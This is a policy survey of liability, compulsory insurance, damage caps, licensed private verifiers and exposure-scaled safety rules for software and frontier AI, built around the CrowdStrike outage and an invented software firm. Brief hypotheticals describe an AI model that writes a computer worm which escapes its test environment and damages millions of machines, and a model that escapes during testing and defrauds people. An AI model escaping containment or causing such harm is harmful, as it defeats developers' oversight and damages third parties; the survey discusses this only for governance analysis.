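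The New York blackout case, *Strauss v. Belle Realty*, shows that even an injured person may have no claim without a contract. The injured tenant had no contract with the electricity company, but his landlord did and could have sued over an injury of his own. Musser proposes a similar limit for software. Makers would owe customers the kind of care that professionals owe their clients, and only people with a contract, or something close to one, could recover financial losses. This would protect makers from an unpredictable number of claims, and protect volunteers who give their code away. It would also let makers ignore the losses of grounded passengers when deciding how much to test.

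Harm can also be spread too thinly for anyone to sue. If a fault costs ten million people $200 each, the total is $2 billion, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover $200. A class action, in which one case covers everybody, can solve this. Musser considers a ban on class actions over software, which would protect makers from ruin. He warns that individuals would then almost never sue, and liability would mainly be a matter between businesses.

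Damages can also deter too little when either of two parties could have prevented the accident. For example, a software supplier can test its updates, and a hospital can keep a backup that does not depend on them. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) studies a rule under which a court blames whichever party could have prevented the harm more cheaply, when neither knows the other's costs in advance. A precaution by one also protects the other from liability, so each has a reason to rely on the other, and both do too little, even if both are rich and victims always sue. A fine for breaking a safety rule avoids this problem because the offender owes it whether or not an accident follows.

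Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa assume an ideal regulator and leave aside the risk of industry influencing it. Their argument is also about strangers who cannot talk to each other, such as two drivers about to collide. A supplier and a large hospital could agree on who takes which precaution, so the argument applies better to small customers who have to accept standard terms.

### Why caps start a race to the courthouse

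People who want to make software firms liable often also want to cap the damages, so that one mistake does not destroy a useful company. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to plan the country's defence against cyberattacks, proposed making software vendors liable for security flaws they failed to fix within 90 days of learning about them. Victims could recover financial losses above $75,000, up to 15 per cent of the vendor's annual revenue.

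It is unclear whether that limit applies to each victim or to all of them together, and Musser finds serious problems either way. When hackers compromised the software company SolarWinds in 2020, 425 of the Fortune 500 were using its product. If each of them could recover 15 per cent of SolarWinds's revenue, the total would be 6,375 per cent of that revenue, so a limit per victim would barely restrict the company's total liability.

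A cap on a vendor's total liability makes its customers compete to sue first. Suppose a vendor has revenue of $4 billion, which caps its liability at $600 million, and 100 customers lose $20 million each. The first 30 to win a final judgment recover everything, and the other 70 get nothing. Every customer therefore has to sue as soon as it suspects a fault, before anybody knows what went wrong. The cap was supposed to protect the vendor, but it gives a reason to sue to customers who might otherwise have waited or settled.

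Caps work better for government fines, because only a few regulators can impose them. They also work better in medical malpractice, where a doctor usually harms one patient at a time and the patients do not compete for the same money. For software, Musser suggests letting the defendant move all claims into a mandatory class action, where a court would divide a limited fund among the victims. The usual American procedure for grouping similar lawsuits would not be enough, because the judge controls only the stages before trial and large companies would resist sharing the money with consumers.

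A compulsory class action would end the race and treat victims more fairly, but it would not make the vendor more careful. With its liability capped at $600 million, the hypothetical company would again have no reason to pay for any testing. Musser also mentions an economic objection to caps in general. If a maker could not raise prices enough to cover the harm its product does, the product may not be worth having, and a cap helps keep it profitable.

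The commission's proposal would not have made CrowdStrike liable for the July 2024 outage, because it covers only flaws that an attacker exploits, and no attacker was involved. Musser adds that the proposal could make such outages more common. A vendor would be tempted to rush out a repair as the 90 days ran out, because it would be liable for the security flaw but not for the computers that the repair broke.

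### Short careers, expected rescues and unfamiliar risks

The company described so far calculates its risks correctly and acts as a single owner would. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists reasons to expect real firms to take even less care. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a stake in the role of insurers, but the evidence on firms' behaviour comes from a wider academic literature.

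Managers hold their posts for only a few years. If the manager who chose the lower testing budget in the software example left after five years, there would be a 98.8 per cent chance that the disaster had not happened by then.

Governments also struggle to promise credibly that they will let a vital company fail. If the owners expect a rescue to save half of their $4 billion, they will spend about $7 million on testing instead of $14 million, which doubles the chance of failure to 0.5 per cent. Suppliers of security software could reasonably expect some help, because their customers depend on only a few suppliers.

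Managers may also misjudge the risk of a disaster that has never happened. People tend to treat very small chances as zero or greatly exaggerate them, and Trout cites research that finds similar biases among managers. Older firms in industries that have already had a catastrophe tend to handle such risks better. CrowdStrike had gone a decade without a catastrophe, by Meyers's account.

Underestimating the risk can weaken the deterrent effect of liability even when the firm is rich. Suppose that the software company owned more than $100 billion but thought failure was only a tenth as likely as it really was. It would spend $23 million on testing instead of $46 million, and the true chance of failure would be 0.1 per cent, ten times the right level. If it owned only $4 billion and made the same mistake, it would spend nothing on testing.

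Shavell extends the model to a regulator that knows more about the danger than firms do. Firms with $80,000 of assets and a 90 per cent chance of being sued expect a hidden part of the harm to average $10,000. If they are right, the best standard to use alongside liability is $70, as before. If the regulator knows that the hidden harm is $20,000, the best standard rises to $81. If there is no hidden harm, it falls to zero, because firms are already too careful. An agency that collected reports of near misses from many companies might have this advantage. It would lack that advantage with a new kind of AI system that its own developers did not understand, unless the agency had done its own investigation.

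### Whether negligence or sheer size would be enough

Strict liability causes part of the shortfall in care, and a negligence rule can reduce it. A firm that takes enough care owes nothing under negligence, whereas under strict liability more care only makes it less likely to owe damages. Shavell proves that under negligence, firms therefore take proper care once their assets pass a threshold that is lower than the harm they might cause. At that threshold, strict liability would still leave them taking too little care.

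In the software example, the required level would be $46.1 million of testing. A company with $4 billion at stake would test less and risk losing everything, at an expected cost of $23.9 million. It would do the required testing only if it owned at least about $37 billion.

| Company's assets | Testing under strict liability | Chance of failure | Testing under negligence | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
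| $4 billion | $13.9 million | 0.25% | $13.9 million | 0.25% |
| $20 billion | $30.0 million | 0.05% | $30.0 million | 0.05% |
| $40 billion | $36.9 million | 0.025% | $46.1 million | 0.01% |
| $100 billion | $46.1 million | 0.01% | $46.1 million | 0.01% |

Negligence is therefore an improvement only for large companies. It also requires a court to know how much testing was enough, whereas Weil prefers strict liability because it leaves that judgment to the developer. If the court requires too little testing, the firm will do no more than that.

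The largest technology companies may be rich enough for liability to deter them. Trout doubts that inability to pay is the main problem for major AI developers. He tests this with a hypothetical bill of $20 billion, which he takes to be about the most that insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay it. Trout thought it would probably bankrupt smaller start-ups, with the possible exception of Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion. Those figures date from mid-2025, and the leading start-ups have since grown so much that his estimate for them is out of date.

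But the harm can far exceed the $20 billion limit on insurance. The invented failure would cost five times that amount, and the catastrophe in Weil's clinical trial example would cost fifty times as much. A company's market value is also a poor guide to what victims could collect, because it reflects the profits investors expect, and they would expect much less from a company that had just caused a catastrophe.

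The fear of losing future profits in bankruptcy can make a firm careful, even if victims would never receive those profits. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which bankruptcy costs the owners their future profits as well as their current assets. If a huge lawsuit is the main threat to the firm's survival, the firm may take more care than society would want. If poor sales are the greater threat, it may take less care than Shavell's model predicts, since spending money on safety brings that failure closer. A profitable supplier with loyal customers has more reason to protect its future than a start-up that may run out of money next year.

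Customers can also punish a careless firm by leaving, as some of CrowdStrike's did. Trout therefore expects liability to matter more when a product harms outsiders than when it harms its buyers. If a hospital cancels an operation because of a faulty update, for example, the patient cannot punish the supplier by leaving, because the hospital is the customer.

The evidence that limited assets make firms careless comes mostly from outside software. Trout reports strong evidence from studies of environmental harm, including Judson Boomhower's work on drilling companies. One possible complication is that a firm facing bankruptcy pays for safety partly with money its victims would otherwise receive, which makes safety cheaper for the firm. This hardly matters for rare disasters, because when the chance of failure is 0.25 per cent, the discount is about a quarter of a cent on each dollar spent on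 safety.

Shavell considers several ways to give firms more to lose. A minimum asset requirement would work in principle, but the software company would need $100 billion in assets, and the rule would shut out firms that could easily afford the $10 million a year of expected harm that remains after proper testing. Courts could make parent companies pay for harm caused by their subsidiaries, but this helps only if the parent is rich. Prison sentences could deter managers who have little money at stake, but they are costly for society to impose. Compulsory insurance would turn the rare loss into a regular premium, if an insurer were willing to cover it and could tell whether the firm was taking care.

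## Insurers and licensed private verifiers as regulators

An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to check on the firm that might cause it. Some writers therefore want private bodies to do much of the checking, provided those bodies would lose money or a licence for doing it badly. The state would still have to make firms buy insurance, or decide who may certify firms.

### Turning a distant loss into a yearly bill

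A firm that could not pay for a catastrophe has little reason to insure against one, because bankruptcy already limits what it can lose. Most proposals therefore make insurance compulsory. Trout explains that a premium based on risk makes the firm pay for the expected loss in installments, starting before any disaster. A firm that takes more care then pays less this year, whether or not the disaster happens. He cites Boomhower's research on drilling companies as evidence that such a requirement can improve safety.

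The invented software company from the previous section has $4 billion in assets and sells software whose failure would do $100 billion of harm. Left alone, it spends $13.9 million a year on testing and has a 0.25 per cent chance of failure. If the law made it insure the whole $100 billion, at a premium equal to the expected claims, it would pay $250 million a year. Raising its testing budget to $46.1 million would cut the premium to $10 million, so an extra $32 million of testing would save $240 million in premiums. Its managers would see that saving while they were still in their jobs.

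This works only if the insurer can see how much testing the company does. Otherwise the premium stays the same however careful the company is, and a fully insured company gains nothing by testing. Economists call this moral hazard. The table shows how much depends on whether the insurer can see the testing.

| Compulsory cover | Can the insurer see the testing? | Testing | Chance of failure | Expected harm per year |
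|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $13.9 million | 0.25% | $250 million |
| $20 billion | Yes | $31.8 million | 0.04% | $42 million |
| $20 billion | No | $13.9 million | 0.25% | $250 million |
| $100 billion | Yes | $46.1 million | 0.01% | $10 million |
| $100 billion | No | nothing | 1% | $1 billion |

Insurance brings most of the benefit even when it covers only a fifth of the loss, provided the insurer can observe how much care the insured takes. If the insurer cannot observe this, full cover is worse than no insurance.

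Insurers can limit moral hazard by leaving part of each loss with the customer, inspecting the business, requiring particular precautions, or refusing to pay when the customer has broken the terms. Some have also paid for safety research. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with fires caused by electrical equipment. Its mark became a test of whether a product was insurable, and legislators later wrote it into law. But the paper also lists cases in which insurers charged too little in order to win customers, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information.

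### Risks without a history, and losses without a payer

Insurers usually approach a new risk by selling small policies and raising the limits as claims come in. Trout and colleagues doubt that this will work for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision. The length of the tasks that agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, so past claims involve systems that customers no longer use. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers test each system and use its scores in place of a claims history. Testing could show how often a customer service agent invents a refund policy, but it is much less informative about a failure that might happen once in a thousand years.

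Insurers also need enough money to pay claims. Trout and colleagues expect catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. For larger losses, they would rely mainly on governments. Trout's own upper limit of $20 billion is based on the largest policies he could find, which cover airlines and nuclear operators for a few billion dollars each. Some companies combine these policies. American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of surplus capital, but it also has to back all their other policies.

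Setting capital aside for one rare disaster is expensive. If investors wanted an extra 3 per cent a year for putting $20 billion at risk, the invented company's insurer would have to pay them $600 million a year, while expected claims under the table's second row would be only about $8 million. Insurers normally avoid this cost by using the same capital to back thousands of unrelated risks, but they cannot do so when one fault would make thousands of customers claim at once.

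The largest AI developers could pay a $20 billion bill themselves, so Trout thinks insurance would mainly help in ways other than covering it. He thinks neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. This is an intuition about two people, but there are other reasons developers take too little care. They are racing for customers, rivals can copy their safety research, and the founders who succeed may be those who most underestimate the danger. A premium set by a less optimistic insurer would help with this last problem.

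He therefore proposes a narrow requirement that a few major developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). The mutual could pay for safety research without losing the benefit to a competing insurer. Developers could not use a pure captive (an insurer owned by the one firm it covers), because they would in effect be insuring themselves.

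In Trout's view, insurance, like liability, should matter less when the victims are the firm's own customers. One of his examples, an AI coding agent that causes widespread shutdowns by introducing a bug into a major technology platform, closely resembles the CrowdStrike outage. By this reasoning, compulsory insurance would make less difference for harm to CrowdStrike's customers than for harm to those customers' passengers and patients.

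### What insurers cover and what they exclude

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 threats involving AI with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers had taken a public position on 461 of the possible combinations. They claimed to offer cover in 53 per cent of these, excluded it in 20 per cent, and left it unclear in the rest. The figures come mostly from marketing and public filings rather than signed contracts, so the share that insurers would pay for is probably lower.

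Several insurers offer cover for false statements by chatbots and for copyright claims, but none of these products covers the losses that accumulate when one AI model fails and many insured businesses claim at once. Leung and colleagues explain that such losses are not independent, have no clear maximum, and would require a higher premium than customers would pay. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, and they advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at those suppliers for now. Trout adds that existing policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure as well. Private insurers are therefore withdrawing from covering correlated failures, where regulation is most needed.

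Insurers also don't seem to concentrate on the threats that occur most often. A companion study that Leung and colleagues describe matched the same threats to 3,054 reported incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, although the study found no incidents of it. Only three covered fraud using faked voices or video, the most frequent recent threat. This suggests that insurers have chosen what to cover partly by what is easy to define and sell, although incident counts don't show what each incident cost.

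### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power once posed the same difficulty, because an accident could cost more than any operator owned and insurers had almost no claims to learn from. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which now combines compulsory insurance, shared payments and a limit on liability.

The operator of a large reactor site must buy $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, at no more than about $25 million per reactor a year. They may also owe a 5 per cent surcharge for claims and legal costs. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions together provide roughly $16 billion. The operators' liability ends there, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

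The policy covers whoever is legally responsible, including a supplier, so victims do not have to work out which company to pursue. After a serious enough accident, operators also give up most of their legal defences. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers alone would be liable for catastrophes and near misses, regardless of fault, up to a limit. He argues that insurers could not offer affordable cover without the limit.

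The shared payments do little by themselves to make an operator careful. After a $10 billion accident, the first layer would pay $500 million, and every operator, including the one that caused the accident, would owe the same $100 million per reactor towards the rest. The operator that caused the accident would, however, also lose its plant.

Trout gives more credit to the inspections that developed around the insurance. American Nuclear Insurers, the only provider of this liability cover, sends specialist engineers to the plants and shares their recommendations with the operators. It sets premiums partly by modelling how an accident might unfold, to make up for the lack of past claims. A separate mutual that insures the operators' own losses requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects itself. When one utility ignored the institute's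 warnings, the institute took its concerns to the utility's board and the public regulator, and the utility's two most senior executives lost their jobs.

The institute could threaten to involve the Nuclear Regulatory Commission because the commission licenses every reactor and can shut it down. Private inspection therefore worked alongside public licensing. The nuclear record does not show that insurers could replace a regulator, and Trout does not claim that they could.

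Software would be harder for such insurers to inspect. A reactor's design changes slowly, and engineers understand how it can fail. CrowdStrike changed its rules many times a day, and AI developers cannot fully explain how their models work. There are also far fewer leading AI developers than reactors, so five of them would have to promise $3 billion each to match the nuclear operators' second layer.

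The limit on liability would conflict with Weil's approach, which is meant to charge developers for risks too large to insure. A $16 billion limit would cover less than 2 per cent of the $1 trillion catastrophe in his clinical trial example. Trout reports that Weil would also have insurance pay only after the developer had lost all its own assets. This leaves the developer with more to lose than under nuclear insurance, which pays first.

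Musser's objections to liability caps apply only in part to the Price-Anderson Act. Under the Act, claimants don't have to rush to sue before the money runs out, because a single federal court can take all the claims and divide the money. But his economic objection still holds, since a cap can keep a product profitable even if it does more harm than good.

### Making rivals pay the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) borrows the idea of shared payments but does not require insurance. If a frontier AI firm caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the other frontier firms would have to pay the rest, with riskier firms owing more. American states already use a similar arrangement for insurance companies, which help pay the customers of a competitor that fails.

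Friedman's main aim is to give firms a reason to watch each other. Suppose the invented company has four much richer rivals, each able to pay a quarter of the $96 billion that the company could not pay. At a 0.25 per cent chance of failure, each rival would expect to lose $60 million a year. If the company spent $32 million more on testing, each rival's expected loss would fall to $2.4 million. The four would save $230 million together, so they could pay for the testing and still come out well ahead. If each rival owned only $4 billion, as the company does, the four would save just $38 million together, little more than the testing would cost.

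Rivals would first need to know how much testing the company did, but competitors have good reasons to hide this from each other. Each rival would also prefer the other three to pay. Friedman suggests the firms could agree on outside audits and share safety tools, with an exemption from competition law if necessary. They might also form a mutual insurer that charged careless members more.

A firm might take more risks if its rivals have to pay for a disaster it causes. Friedman's simplest answer is to make that firm spend everything it has before the others pay anything. Its own incentive to be careful then stays the same, so any improvement has to come from pressure by its rivals.

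The formula for dividing the bill could weaken that pressure. Friedman suggests estimating each firm's riskiness from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These measure a firm's size rather than how careful it is, so a firm that doubled its testing would owe the same share unless the formula also counted audit or test results.

### Licensing the verifiers

An insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk. The alternative is to license private inspectors and threaten to revoke their licences. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this for AI in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme, a government licenses several private regulators. Each regulated company must choose one but can switch, so the regulators compete on cost and quality. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to produce better methods of oversight, including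 some that use AI.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) builds on their idea but makes it voluntary. A public commission would license the verifiers after examining their technical competence and independence from the industry. Each verifier would write its own safety and security standards and audit its clients once a year. It might check how a developer protects its model against attempts to bypass the safeguards, or how it detects customers making illegal requests. The commission would review the verifiers periodically but would have no broad power to write rules itself.

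A certified developer would be immune from tort claims when someone else misused its model. Ball compares AI with the telephone network, whose owner does not have to compensate people defrauded by a caller. He also worries that a single bad court ruling could set back the American industry. The immunity would not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its own use of a model caused the harm. For example, people defrauded by a model that escaped during testing could still sue.

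An update that crashed customers' computers would not count as misuse either, so Ball's certificate would not protect a developer in CrowdStrike's position. For misuse, however, the verifier's standard would replace most of the threat of a lawsuit. If that standard were too low, the developer would have little financial reason to exceed it. Ball is open to weaker protection, such as immunity only for incidents below $500 million, or a presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove.

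### How verifiers might compete by being lenient

A developer might prefer the most lenient verifier. To discourage this, Ball proposes that if the commission found a verifier negligent, it could revoke the verifier's licence, and every developer the verifier had certified would lose its immunity. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a verifier known for careless clients.

This works only if the commission notices the leniency and is willing to act on it. Because there are only a few frontier developers, one verifier might certify most of them, and revoking its licence would immediately expose much of the industry to lawsuits. Officials could hesitate to do that, just as governments hesitate to let large banks fail.

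The rarity of disasters also makes a lenient verifier hard to detect. A verifier that approved the invented company's $13.9 million of testing would have about a 93 per cent chance of going thirty years without a failure. During that time it could win clients from stricter competitors and appear to have an excellent record. If the commission waited for harm before investigating, the verifier would face the same weak incentive as the firms it inspects. Ball provides for regular reviews, but to catch leniency the commission would need enough expertise to judge the tests itself. A large part of the case for private verifiers is that governments lack that expertise.

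Trout and colleagues argue that insurers are better placed than verifiers because insurers pay when their judgement is wrong. An insurer could require its customers to use a verifier and refuse to accept lenient verifiers. But this arrangement would be least useful for correlated failures, which insurers are trying not to cover.

### What legislatures have enacted

California's SB 813 initially resembled Ball's model, but amendments removed its main incentive for certification. In the first version, the Attorney General would have designated private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would have been a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The next version replaced the defence with a presumption of reasonable care, which later versions dropped (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The California Senate Rules Committee (2026) identifies the bill's source as Fathom,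 an organisation where Ball was a fellow.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to use one. If someone sues, an audit under the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. A verifier may take payment from the company it assesses as long as the payment does not depend on the result, but it could still lose next year's contract by being strict. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed a second bill at the same time, creating a state register of AI auditors.

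Legislators also changed what the auditors would check. An earlier version defined an audit as assessing whether an AI system met the minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security under state law. The final law refers instead to the company's internal controls and processes for complying with state law, which a company could have in place and still release a dangerous model.

Illinois went further by making audits compulsory. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must have suitable experience and access to all the necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026). Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement follows later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The auditors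 will check whether developers comply with the act, which mainly requires them to disclose how they plan to reduce catastrophic risks. The audits make it harder for a developer to ignore its own plan, but do not ensure that the plan is good enough.

Other legislatures have taken smaller steps. In April 2026, Virginia ordered a study of independent verification, as Fathom (2026) announced, and Connecticut's legislature passed a bill that includes a voluntary pilot. In Congress, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July to create a national market of verifiers. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill under which large developers would hire federally licensed verifiers.

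None of the state measures gives certified developers the immunity that Ball proposed, so a developer that volunteers for an audit in California gains little legal protection. The measures also cover only AI, and none would have required anyone to check CrowdStrike's update.

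## The case for checks before release, scaled to exposure

A law requiring someone to check updates like CrowdStrike's would impose costs on careful firms as well as careless ones. The argument that this would be worthwhile has four premises:

1. The worst failures do harm that nobody can undo or pay for.
2. A required standard influences even a firm that could not pay for the harm.
3. Precautions cost little compared with the harm they prevent.
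4. Someone can tell how many people depend on a product before it fails.

If all four are true, the state should require precautions before release, and more of them for products on which more people depend.

### What the premises need

The first condition requires failures that kill people or cost more than the maker owns, and most software failures so far do not meet it. The July 2024 outage cost billions of dollars, but a rich enough firm could have repaid most of that. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) compare frontier AI with nuclear power, where an accident could cost more than the whole industry could pay. Sharing the bill among rivals, as Friedman suggests, would not cover such an accident. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) object that inability to pay is mainly a problem of small firms, whereas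 governments often regulate large ones. But a large firm has the same problem if its product could do harm many times greater than its assets.

A standard can influence such a firm because the penalty only has to exceed what the firm gains by breaking the rule. The hypothetical software company gains about $23 million a year by testing too little. If inspectors had an even chance of noticing, a fine of $46 million would cancel that gain. Liability would need to threaten the company with the full $100 billion loss, but its assets are only $4 billion. The standard works only if inspectors can recognise poor testing before anything goes wrong.

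Fines may also fail to deter a firm that is already close to ruin. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has caused more harm than it can pay for and is waiting for the court's judgment. Such a developer may take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. A regulator with the power to stop the developer's work could still prevent it from taking those risks.

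The cost of precautions has to be weighed against expected harm, not the worst case alone. Spending $46 million on testing to prevent a $100 billion disaster is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by at least 1 in 2,200. Weil adds that developers who expect to be liable would probably adopt any precaution that clearly passes a cost-benefit test, with or without a rule. That is plausible for a developer that could pay for the harm, but the invented company would stop at $13.9 million of testing.

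Basing duties on exposure is practical because a maker usually knows how many copies of its product are running, though not how many passengers or patients depend on each one. It knows much less about the chance that all the copies will fail together. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, accepts similar reasoning. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) allows officials facing uncertainty to give more weight to the consequences of an accident than to its likelihood.

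User numbers are a poor guide to exposure for frontier AI. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagine researchers asking a new model to write a computer worm, which then escapes from the test environment and damages property on millions of machines. The model has no customers at that point, so a rule for AI would also have to depend on what a model can do.

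### Regulation first, with lawsuits in support

Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary" role in governing frontier AI. They would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. They want lawsuits to fill the gap until Congress or the states create a strong regulator, and to support that regulator afterwards.

The case for checks before release rests on more than developers' inability to pay. Judges sometimes limit damages because they consider an enormous award unfair. Cases can take years, and most viable claims settle before judgment, so courts have few chances to establish what reasonable care means for AI.

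They also worry about something like the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins the auction. Suppose five companies each have a model that would cause $1 billion in expected harm and earn $800 million. None should release its model. But if their estimates of the harm range from $600 million to $1.4 billion, the company with the lowest estimate will release its model, even if it expects to pay for all the harm. Liability depends on each company's own estimate of the risk, while a required precaution applies whatever the company believes.

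Ramakrishnan has since put more weight on a different problem. The threat of lawsuits can discourage a developer from investigating a danger, because the investigation creates evidence that a future plaintiff could use. Ramakrishnan finds this especially troubling for AI because developers have most of the expertise needed to understand the risks. Legislatures could raise the damages owed by developers that failed to hire independent investigators, but Ramakrishnan doubts that this would be enough. The article otherwise defends negligence law as the best basis for AI liability, but it concludes that independent parties need legal power to check developers' work before harm occurs.

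### Becoming critical by spreading

In SC Media's *Fallout from the CrowdStrike outage*, Andy Ellis of the investment firm YL Ventures makes a similar case for ordinary software. He argues that security software has become critical infrastructure because it runs on so many important machines and can stop them all. It does not meet the test governments usually apply, which is whether a country could function without it, since few businesses would notice if it disappeared.

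Ellis wants Congress to regulate companies whose software runs inside critical infrastructure. Each company would list the losses it must never cause, identify what could lead to them and report its controls. CrowdStrike would presumably have had to list a simultaneous crash of its customers' computers and explain why it sent rule files to everyone at once. Existing rules are mainly meant to keep attackers out, and Ellis notes that they do less to ensure that the software is reliable.

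### What "in proportion" can mean

Let n be the number of people exposed to a product, h the harm to each if it fails everywhere, and p the yearly chance of such a failure. The expected harm is p × n × h. If society will tolerate at most B of expected harm a year from one product, then

p ≤ B / (n × h).

When a product has ten times as many users, its tolerable chance of failure is a tenth as large. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, an engineering textbook, illustrates this with a car whose technical faults have a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone each year. If the maker sells 1,000 cars, the faults kill one person a century on average. If it sells 10 million, they kill 100 people a year. The public may not accept that many deaths, even though each driver's risk is the same.

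B need not grow with the number of users, even though they all benefit from the product, because one improvement to a program protects every copy. Cars are different. A safer brake has to go into every car, so the cost of safety rises with sales as fast as the harm does, and the best level of safety per car does not change. For the invented company, the lowest total cost to society always leaves $10 million of expected harm a year, provided the possible loss is at least $1 billion. The optimal chance of failure is therefore inversely proportional to the loss, while each tenfold increase in the loss adds only $23 million to the testing budget.

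### How industry limits large accidents

A rule based on expected harm treats 100 deaths every year the same as 100,000 deaths once in a thousand years. Industrial safety regulators often want to limit large accidents separately. To do this they use F-N criteria, where F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. TU Delft gives the general form of the limit:

F(N) ≤ C / N^α.

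C sets how strict the limit is, and α sets how quickly it tightens as accidents get larger. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer if α is 1, and a hundred times rarer if α is 2.

HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of the industrial plants on Canvey Island in the Thames. Ministers judged the risk from the plants just tolerable after improvements. HSE set only this one point, but its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of chemical sites and since withdrawn, extended it to other accident sizes with α = 1, so that F(N) ≤ 0.01/N. The Dutch criterion for industrial sites used α = 2 and C = 0.001, so that F(N) ≤ 0.001/N².

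| Deaths | British limit per year | Dutch limit per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 250 million |

Consider a program that controls equipment in 100 hospitals. If it failed everywhere at once, 50 patients would die, and engineers put the chance of such a failure at 1 in 20,000 a year. That is a quarter of the British limit but 125 times the Dutch one. If the program spreads to 1,000 similar hospitals, a failure would kill 500. The program would be no less reliable, but its chance of failure would now be 2.5 times the British limit and 12,500 times the Dutch one.

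The case for the steeper Dutch line is that the public fears one large disaster more than many small accidents with the same total deaths. But a steeper line can lead a government to spend more on preventing a rare disaster than it would need to save the same number of lives elsewhere. HSE reported research questioning this extra weighting and told inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths instead. A failure across many hospitals at once may kill more people than the same failures would separately, because patients cannot move to a hospital that still works. Those extra deaths belong in the estimate of N and do not also justify a steeper line.

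In practice, the countries differed less than these numbers suggest. In Britain, a company whose risk is below the limit still has to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. In the Netherlands, the line was never a strict legal limit, as LPVL's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020) explains, but it helped determine how much local authorities had to justify. According to the Dutch public health institute RIVM, an authority planning new buildings near a transport route for dangerous goods did not have to consider safer alternatives if the risk was below a tenth of the line, but always had to if the risk was above the line.

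The Dutch have since moved away from F-N curves, which officials and citizens found hard to relate to. The Landelijk Expertisecentrum BrandweerBRZO, a Dutch fire-service centre, says in *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020) that the new planning law no longer prescribes a calculated curve, though authorities must still consider the chance of an accident killing ten or more people. Authorities now map the areas around a hazard where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. Britain has kept its approach. In June 2025 HSE was preparing to republish its 2001 framework online and did not intend to change its principles.

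These limits would be hard to apply directly to software. HSE warns that its criterion may not suit even dam failures or crowded stadiums, and most software failures cost money rather than lives. Ordinary testing could not show that a program fails less than once in 250 million years, either. The Dutch practice of demanding more justification as the risk rises is easier to copy.

### Which duties could grow with exposure

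Several duties could apply to software, and they reduce different parts of the expected harm.

| Duty | What it reduces | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | How many users a bad release reaches | Faults that appear only after everyone has the release |
| Tested recovery plan | How long the harm lasts | Harm that nobody can reverse |
| Independent testing | The chance of failure | Very rare failures |
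| Formal verification | The chance of one kind of fault | Faults outside the property proved |
| Prior approval | The chance of a release without good evidence | Dangers the regulator does not understand |

A staged rollout is the natural first requirement, since it could have contained the July 2024 crash. Urgent security updates might need shorter stages, but a rule could still forbid sending them to everyone at once.

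A recovery plan is useful whatever caused the failure. Many organisations were down for days in July 2024 because staff had to repair machines by hand. A maker of widely used software could be required to show, before release, that customers' machines can return to the previous version without a technician present.

Independent testing costs more and requires access to company secrets. Ramakrishnan notes that outside evaluators of AI models depend on developers' goodwill for access, and that many used to work for those developers. A legal right of access would make them less dependent. Aviation is a precedent, since its software standard requires makers to document their work throughout development so that authorities can audit it. Kierans and colleagues argue that this has helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability, although they do not compare aviation with a similar industry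 that lacked such rules.

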